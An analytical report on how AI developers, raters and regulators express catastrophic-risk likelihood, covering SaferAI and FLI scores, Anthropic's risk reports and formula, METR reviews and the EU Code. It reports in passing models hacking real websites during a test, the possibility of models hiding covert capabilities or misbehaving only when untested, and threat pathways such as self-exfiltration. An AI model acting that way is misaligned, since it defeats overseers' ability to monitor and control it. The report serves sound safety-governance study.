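OpenAI, Meta and Magic each scored 10% for a partly numeric tolerance, but none of them had begun to state probabilities. OpenAI and Magic earned the credit for putting rough figures on severe harm, which are severity anchors. Meta earned it for hoping that its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits".

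Meta did best on the verbal criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. The list doesn't specify how much risk of these outcomes Meta would accept, so the verbal criterion is fairly lenient. Google DeepMind scored only 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and said it did not attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned models because those thresholds were exploratory.

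NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability and bases its scoring system on that formula. Cohere assesses the likelihood and severity of various harms, and rates them from "low" to "very high". Both companies scored 3% on risk tolerance. Their ratings help them decide which risks to work on first, but neither names a probability it would refuse to accept.

A company's overall score is a poor indicator of whether its policy says how likely a catastrophe may be. Anthropic ranked first overall because of its governance and safeguards, but it scored 7% on risk tolerance, the same as Microsoft and Amazon.

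### Would copying the best framework help?

SaferAI also calculated what it calls the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. The ceiling is 54% overall, three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. It is highest in governance, at 75%, because at least one company already does well on each of most governance criteria. For example, Naver and OpenAI give their boards a clear role in overseeing risk, and G42 commits to outside audits every year.

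Copying other companies helps much less with risk analysis, where a company that adopted every leading practice would score 39%, and less still with risk tolerance, where it would score 23%. It would score zero on the fully numeric criterion. Its policy would have Meta's list of outcomes to prevent and OpenAI's figures for severity, but no acceptable probability for any of those outcomes.

SaferAI suggests that the ceiling for risk analysis could be low because mature methods may not exist yet, whereas in governance they exist but companies have not adopted them. That may be right, but a ceiling of zero can't establish it, because all twelve companies would score zero whether they were unable to give a number or chose not to. Every company also scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. That promise requires no new science, so some unanimous zeros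 come from choice.

Some frameworks have lost numbers they once had. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold for automated AI research as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3 dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates" instead. The figure concerned capability rather than risk, and would have been much easier to justify than a probability of catastrophe.

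### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers newer texts than SaferAI scored for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the same versions for OpenAI and xAI. Its "Risk Analysis and Evaluation" indicator assesses whether a company has "well-defined risk tolerances that precisely characterize acceptable risk levels" and has turned them into key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which are measurable proxies for the strength of safeguards. When a risk indicator passes a set value, the company should have to meet a matching standard for its safeguards.

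The Institute does not publish a grade for that indicator. Its reviewers give a single letter grade for safety frameworks, which covers four indicators, and each reviewer decides how to weight them. The evidence the Institute gave the reviewers is more useful here because it summarises what each company's documents contain about risk tolerance. The table shows that evidence beside the safety framework grades from this edition and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

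| Company | Harm or risk that its documents define | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage (compliance framework) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm and "significant but not severe" harm, without figures | C+ | C |
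| Meta | Eight described outcomes, and three levels for how far a model could contribute to them | D+ | C- |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from malicious use | D+ | D |

The Institute describes the definitions from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as quantitative, but their figures cover only severity. None of the five companies gives a figure for likelihood. xAI comes closest to combining severity and likelihood in one sentence. It is concerned with events that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths, but it uses "non-trivial" in place of a probability.

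In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic gives detail that its main policy lacks. It says that whether it accepts residual risk "depends on the scale and probability of harm" and on the potential consequences. It decides by reviewing risk tiers that include safety margins. OpenAI's approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is very similar, and the Institute's summary gives no number for the probability Anthropic would accept either.

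The four other companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, have published no safety framework. Their grades range from D- to F. Reviewers raised some grades slightly because the companies had signed general safety commitments or had dedicated safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute found that thresholds across the industry were "rarely quantitative", a weakness it had also seen in earlier editions. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. This criticism is broader than the lack of a likelihood limit, so a company could partly answer it with a benchmark cutoff. To be "risk-tied", the cutoff would also have to be linked to the risk it stands for.

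The changes in grades since December don't track progress in saying how much risk is too much. Anthropic's grade rose even though one reviewer thought its retreat from earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers valued its detailed definitions and its plans for outside review. None of these comments concerns whether Anthropic has said how much risk is too much.

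### How far the ratings can be trusted

SaferAI favours quantified risk management and gives higher scores to companies that practise it. This most affects the finding that every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Such low scores were almost inevitable once SaferAI had found no probabilities. Even a framework with a perfect verbal definition could score only about 27% if it gave no probabilities and did not explain how the company chose its tolerance.

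The verbal scores avoid this problem because they don't require a number, but they are also low, with a median of 25%. Only Meta, OpenAI and xAI reached 50%. Most of the frameworks therefore did not make clear, even in words, how much risk the company would accept.

SaferAI's preference for numbers has little effect on its overall scores. Five of its 65 criteria explicitly require a numeric tolerance or threshold, and together they carry about 9% of the total weight. If every company received full marks on all five, the top score would rise from 34% to about 42%, and the median would stay below 27%. The companies lost most of their marks on the other criteria.

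The scores also depend on judgment, and some are hard to reconcile. OpenAI received 10% on the partly numeric criterion for its figures on severity, while xAI, which also gives such figures, received 0%. SaferAI may have marked xAI down because xAI's figures cover misuse but not loss of control. With the same 10%, xAI's risk tolerance score would rise from 13% to 16% and equal OpenAI's, so differences of a few points between companies mean very little.

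Rankings also vary between raters. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind higher. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes these differences to its focus on the explicit commitments in companies' frameworks, whereas other raters also count research and published test results. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, as it helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. If this influenced G42's scores, it did not influence the one for risk tolerance, which was 7%. Although SaferAI wants numeric tolerances, the framework it helped to write does not include one.

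The zeros for a fully numeric tolerance depend much less on judgment than the other scores do. Deciding whether a definition deserves 25% or 50% takes some interpretation, but anyone could refute a zero by quoting an acceptable probability from the framework. The two raters' agreement adds only modest support because the Future of Life Institute, although its own panel did the grading, took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and also drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. The Institute's reading is valuable mainly because it covers later documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

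SaferAI checked whether frameworks contain certain commitments, but did not judge how good those commitments are. A developer that declared a 10% annual chance of a million deaths acceptable would meet the fully numeric criterion. That policy would be appalling, though the public would at least know about it and could object. A higher score on this criterion would therefore show that a company had stated its tolerance more clearly, but not that it had become safer.

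Both raters rely mainly on what companies publish, and companies' practices can be better or worse than that suggests. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The ratings also can't rule out that a company has an unpublished limit on the probability of catastrophe, but outsiders couldn't hold the company to a limit they had never seen.

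The scores in the table describe the frameworks of 2025 and are not SaferAI's latest, since it last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. For Anthropic, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Institute's evidence extends the finding to June 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, the finding is based on SaferAI's reading of the earlier texts, and any of the seven could have added a number since.

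## Do developers' risk reports put numbers on likelihood?

A company can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without setting a limit on it. Anthropic has published at least five assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models since October 2025, but it states its overall verdicts in words, usually "low" or "very low". In August 2026 it defined one kind of risk with a formula for expected harm, but gave the values of its terms in words. The most specific probabilities connected with these verdicts come from a staff survey and from METR, which reviewed several of the assessments. Those probabilities concern what a model can do, and a catastrophe would also require much else to go wrong.

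| Date | Threat | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by a model | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible (changed to low in August) |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
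| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low |

### From the pilot to Claude Mythos Preview

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own and against the company's intentions in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The researchers were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught.

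The pilot was practice for a document that Anthropic's policy would require once models became more capable. In that document, the company would have to explain how it had reduced risks to acceptable levels. Such a document is usually called a safety case, but Bowman and colleagues avoided the term because it might imply that Anthropic had achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". They set out instead to describe the existing risk, and deliberately kept their estimate separate from any risk tolerance.

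An internal team and METR reviewed the pilot report and endorsed its conclusion, though both doubted some of its arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) interprets "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a catastrophe in this way. This wording doesn't give a magnitude either, since "significant" is as open to interpretation as "very low".

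Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February widened the scope to four threats and to all of the company's models, including those it used only internally. Anthropic also published a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed that report in March 2026. In the broader February report, Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to what it would otherwise have been. This percentage is a relative increase, not an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Anthropic reasoned that if sabotage raises the likelihood of such a catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe.

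The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on how likely the catastrophe would be without the sabotage. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the sabotage would add 1 in 2,000. If it were 10%, the sabotage would add five percentage points, 100 times as much. The 50% also measures only the damage that successful sabotage might do, not how likely the sabotage is.

Anthropic would consider the impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would consider the impact "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the report, seems to fall between these two situations. Anthropic already used it heavily in its own work, sometimes without a human operator, but it was not fully reliable on tasks that would take a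 specialist hours.

Anthropic also promised to assess, for each threat, both the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. For automated research, it called both risks "very low". If ten similar developers each posed an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the industry's risk would be about 1 in 1,000, so "very low" would have to cover at least a tenfold range.

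In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and divided the risk into two parts. To cause harm, the model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed despite the safeguards:

probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds

If each probability is 1 in 100, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000, and if each is 1 in 1,000, it is 1 in a million. Anthropic assessed the two parts separately and combined them into an overall rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models". It thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, which would make attempts less likely. But the model was also better at getting around restrictions, and people were letting it work more autonomously.

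The comparison with previous models is useful because it shows that the risk rose, even though the main description stayed "very low". Anthropic first wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. The revised version kept the verdict but limited this reassurance to "significant improvement" on the failures already identified in the model.

The two main verdicts, "very low" and "low", are close enough that Anthropic once mixed them up. On 25 June 2026, it corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of its next model. The executive summary had described alignment risk as "low", while the relevant section called it "very low" (Anthropic, 2026).

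### The August 2026 formula

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. Its chapter on misalignment has the most explicit risk argument in the series, made up of eight numbered claims and a formula.

In this argument, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The risk is an expected loss, the total catastrophic harm that one should expect from all such computations after allowing for safeguards.

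Anthropic then divides the total into three terms. Most of its argument concerns "covered" risk, which comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and leads to harm along one of eight pathways. In one pathway, a model copies itself out of the company's control, and in another, it undermines decisions within a major government. The other two terms account for pathways missing from the list and for deliberately engineered misalignment.

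Covered risk has three parts. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists, for example because it has observed it. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For the last two kinds, Anthropic considers only misalignment that is still unknown and severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. In words, the formula is:

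total risk = covered risk + risk from other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each of the three parts of covered risk is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

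The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these are accounting identities. They would hold for a harmless model and for a catastrophic one, so whether the risk is low depends entirely on the values that go into them. Anthropic's values are:

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
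| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No apparent rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

The low values depend heavily on the first of the eight claims, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and restrain them. Finding no sign of dangerous goals is good evidence that there are none if models lack these abilities, but much weaker evidence if they have them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and lists as a limitation that models might hide more than it believes.

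Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The arguments from experience with earlier models and from the company's alignment tests each support a rating of "unlikely". Two others each support "somewhat unlikely": one draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the other on a review of how Anthropic trained the current models. Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap.

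Suppose the probability would be 50% without this evidence, and that each "unlikely" argument alone would reduce it to 15% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 30%. If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same assumption, they mostly repeat one another and the probability stays near 15%. Anthropic's arguments are probably in between, because they draw on different evidence but several depend on models being unable to hide what they are doing.

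Anthropic concludes from these claims that covered risk is "very low", but raises its overall verdict to "low" because it is uncertain about the argument.

### What "low" could mean in the formula

The formula provides a way to test how precise the verbal ratings are. The two columns below assign different hypothetical numbers to the same ratings, with harm measured in expected deaths over a year. Each product lists its factors in the order of the formula, except that for context-dependent misalignment the first figure combines probability and harm.

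| Type of misalignment | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 180 | 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.4 = 4,000 | 0.00001 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Covered risk | 4,380 deaths a year | 2.19 deaths a year |

The totals differ by a factor of 2,000, though both columns are based on reasonable readings of the words. In many conversations, "very low" could mean a 1% chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance. Anthropic's description fits both models, but a regulator that allowed no more than 100 expected deaths a year would reject the first and accept the second.

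The two readings of known misalignment differ by a factor of 100 on harm and 20 on the unmitigated fraction, so their products differ by a factor of 2,000. Breaking a risk into separate terms therefore doesn't automatically make an estimate more precise. It does make disagreement easier to locate, because a critic can accept one term and reject another.

In both columns, unknown pervasive misalignment accounts for about 91% of the total. Anthropic does not appear to rate the harm from such misalignment, so both columns assume a million deaths. If that harm were ten times as large, the total would be roughly nine times as large, but every published rating would stay the same.

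Thezvi disputes another term in the same product. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Thezvi thinks mitigation would be unlikely, because such misalignment must already have escaped detection across a broad range of situations. In the loose reading, the total would rise from 4,380 to 10,380 deaths a year if the safeguards prevented none of this harm.

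Because of this objection, an analyst using any numerical version of the formula can't just multiply the other terms by the fraction of harm that safeguards usually miss. The analyst needs the fraction they miss when misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. Safeguards that work well on ordinary failures may work badly in that case.

Thezvi is also sceptical about the low rating for unmitigated harm in the other two products. In a test Anthropic ran, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents are evidence about how reliably Anthropic notices what its models do, although they were not catastrophes. Thezvi also suspects that context-dependent misalignment could be the more dangerous kind, because a model might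 be misaligned when it is confident nobody is testing it.

Anthropic lists eight pathways and claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk from any others is low. Thezvi considers the list useful but doubts that one can infer much about other pathways from ruling out these eight, because they are precisely the ones Anthropic thought about how to prevent.

Thezvi nevertheless broadly agrees that risk from current models was low, and welcomes the report because Anthropic disclosed a good deal of information that it could have kept private.

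### Why Anthropic changed two verdicts

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that Anthropic's August report raised misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", so the change reflected doubt about those arguments more than a new conclusion from them.

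Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the draft and had given it access to internal documents and discussions. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise the verdict as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, which Anthropic accepted as fair.

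A simpler reason for the higher verdict is that the formula for total risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates "low" in its eighth claim. A sum of positive terms can't be smaller than any one of them, so, as thezvi notes, the total must be at least "low" even if covered risk is "very low". If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could have seen this by adding up the terms.

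The second change concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now says that the risk its models posed in February was "low", revised from the "very low" it originally published. The February report had not considered the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have stopped models from helping with chemical and biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers.

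Anthropic then used another model to search the exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

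Anthropic's February report left out a route to harm altogether, so more precise values for the routes it did consider would not have helped. A numeric estimate would also have needed an allowance for omissions. One way to estimate that allowance is to check how often past assessments missed something important, as the February report did.

From the words alone, a reader can rank threats within a single report and see which way Anthropic thinks they are moving. In February, for example, Anthropic considered novel weapons a greater risk than automated research. The size of a change is much harder to judge. During 2026 Anthropic switched between "low" and "very low" to fix a drafting error, to allow for uncertainty, and to account for a gap that had lasted eleven months. A reader can't tell from the words whether any of these changes meant the risk was 10% higher or 100 times as high.

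The reader also can't tell whether a risk is acceptable. Anyone can compare the death rate in a British industry with HSE's limit. Anthropic's policy has no such limit, so if the misalignment verdict rises from "very low" to "low", readers can't measure how much closer the risk is to being unacceptable. In February, Anthropic judged that its activities "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because it considered all the risks low. To check that judgment, an outsider would need to know roughly what the benefits were worth and how large a risk they could justify.

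Reports are also harder to compare when Anthropic changes what it is assessing. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" relevant attackers, but by August it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might significantly help such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may define the danger better, but a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold in both reports could easily conclude that little had changed.

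### METR's reviews and the "less than 50%" survey

In its review of the February chapter on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low", but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

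METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. All 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 40% or at 1 in 1,000. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same problem.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly gave that answer, so it would have been more accurate to say that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

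METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Respondents could also see that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier research on programmers.

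METR recommended that a survey question about capability include an option closer to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let employees enter any percentage. This is a rare example of someone attaching a number to a verdict such as "very low". METR did not say that a 1% chance of catastrophe was acceptable or that the actual risk was 1%.

The chance of catastrophe by this route can be written as another product:

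probability of catastrophe = probability that the model can automate research × probability of catastrophe if it can

If the second probability were 1%, a survey answer of 49% would imply a risk of about 1 in 200, and an answer of 0.9% would imply about 1 in 11,000. The survey could not distinguish between these cases, and it did not address the second probability.

The product may also leave out part of the danger. METR argued that AI could speed up progress enormously before it replaced researchers completely, for example if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. It therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.

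METR based its own agreement with "very low" largely on other evidence, namely the results of its evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its verdict in February. The verdict may well have been correct then, but readers had less reason to believe it than they did in May.

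METR also reviewed two chapters of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could examine its reasoning but not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, as it had with the February review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

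For the chapter on automated research, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was "low", but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

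The two organisations could therefore agree on the risk while disagreeing about the threshold meant to warn of it. Their disagreement is easy enough to follow because a doubling is a definite quantity, even if it is hard to measure. If METR had instead judged the risk to be "somewhat low" rather than "low", readers could not have told how far apart the two were.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

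There is less evidence about other developers. When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot in October 2025, they knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. That claim covers only safeguard failures, so competitors may have estimated probabilities in other documents or in private. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability of harm.

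The closest thing to a common assessment comes from outside the companies, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This pilot study examined the risks from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally, in particular the risk that agents might start operating without their developer's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR assessed the four participants over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. When companies assess themselves, one company's "low" may be another's "very low", and using a single assessor avoids this problem.

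## Do codes, laws and regulators ask for a number?

No code or law of 2024 to 2026 appears to set an acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest by requiring developers to estimate how probable a harm is, but they may answer in words such as "unlikely", and they choose for themselves what is acceptable. California's law gives figures for severity but uses only the word "material" for likelihood.

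| Instrument | Likelihood | Severity | Who fixes the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No figure, though companies may use estimates of risk | "Severe" risks, without a figure | Each company |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | An estimate in numbers or words, but no limit | An estimate in numbers or words, but no minimum | Each developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office |
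| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Each developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | "Unreasonable risk" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | The developer at first, then the state if it took the developer to court |
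| US AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No figure | No figure | Each organisation |

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntary promises that Britain and South Korea announced together. More companies had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them.

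A company may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it, safeguards, estimates of risk or other relevant factors. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company could therefore have declared that a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people was intolerable, or used a capability threshold, as most did.

The commitments are stricter about what a company must do at a threshold than about where the threshold should be. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company decides which risks are intolerable and agrees not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below that level. A company that sets a high threshold can therefore keep this promise easily.

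In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the summit's hosts announced that 27 nations would also develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. The nations would agree when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations. Shared capability thresholds would make companies' policies easier to compare, but they would not set a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

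### What the EU Code requires on probability and severity

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm, which is close to the ISO/IEC safety definition. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These are risks specific to such models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article does not specify how far developers must reduce these risks, and the definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss.

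The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Before releasing a model, they must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, and determine whether the risks are acceptable.

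As part of the analysis, signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. These estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the Code gives three examples:

- a verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a verbal matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high";
- a numeric matrix, in the form "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage".

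A purely qualitative estimate therefore complies with the Code's rules on format. A developer can discharge the duty to estimate probability by writing "unlikely".

The numeric example is a blank template with no time period, which matters because a 2% chance of disaster every year adds up to about 18% over ten years. The template also measures harm only in euros, so a developer worried about an epidemic would need to add a scale for deaths.

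Verbal estimates could eventually become harder to defend because the Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what is already best practice. If numerical risk models became the state of the art, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could argue that a developer using only verbal estimates had used an outdated method. The developer could reply that the Code explicitly permits qualitative estimates. This seems to be the better argument, since the permission is specific and the duty to be state-of-the-art is general.

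The Code uses numbers for other things. Under its terms, developers should expect outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may express this estimate as a probability distribution. For example, a developer might write that there is a 60% chance of reaching the next tier by June, which is the probability of a new capability rather than of harm.

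### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable under the Code

The Code separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. To make that decision, each developer defines "systemic risk tiers" in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. A developer may add other measures to the definition, including risk estimates.

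Under this rule, a developer cannot define its tiers by probability alone for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For example, a tier defined as "any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing 1,000 deaths" would break the rule because it does not include a capability. The developer could add that limit to a tier that also describes what the model can do. For other systemic risks, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and these could consist only of a probability.

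The Code therefore requires a probability estimate but no limit to compare it with. A developer must consider its earlier analysis, including the estimated probability, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose it estimates a 3% annual chance of a major cyberattack. Its framework might have three tiers that describe, without percentages, what a model can do to well-defended computer networks. The developer could then accept or reject the 3% risk without contradicting its framework.

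The developer must also justify how its tiers ensure that each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The overall risk is hard to judge when likelihoods are given in words. If a developer puts each of the four named risks at 1 in 1,000 a year, and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs in a year is about 1 in 250. Ratings of "unlikely" can't be combined by calculation, so a developer could well meet its standard for each risk and have no good way to tell whether it meets one for all of them together.

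Signatories must apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty: a model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and people or models may get around the safeguards. The Code suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. With a numeric limit, a developer could use that record to calculate the margin. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and earlier estimates had been up to five times too low, the developer could require an estimate below 1 in 50,000. The Code says only that the margin must be "appropriate". OpenAI's margin allows for doubt about a model's capabilities, not about the probability of harm.

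Under the Code, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, then repeat the assessment. This is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, which describes much of what it recommends as more than one company can promise. But the Code defines acceptance criteria as those the developer's own framework uses to decide that risks are acceptable.

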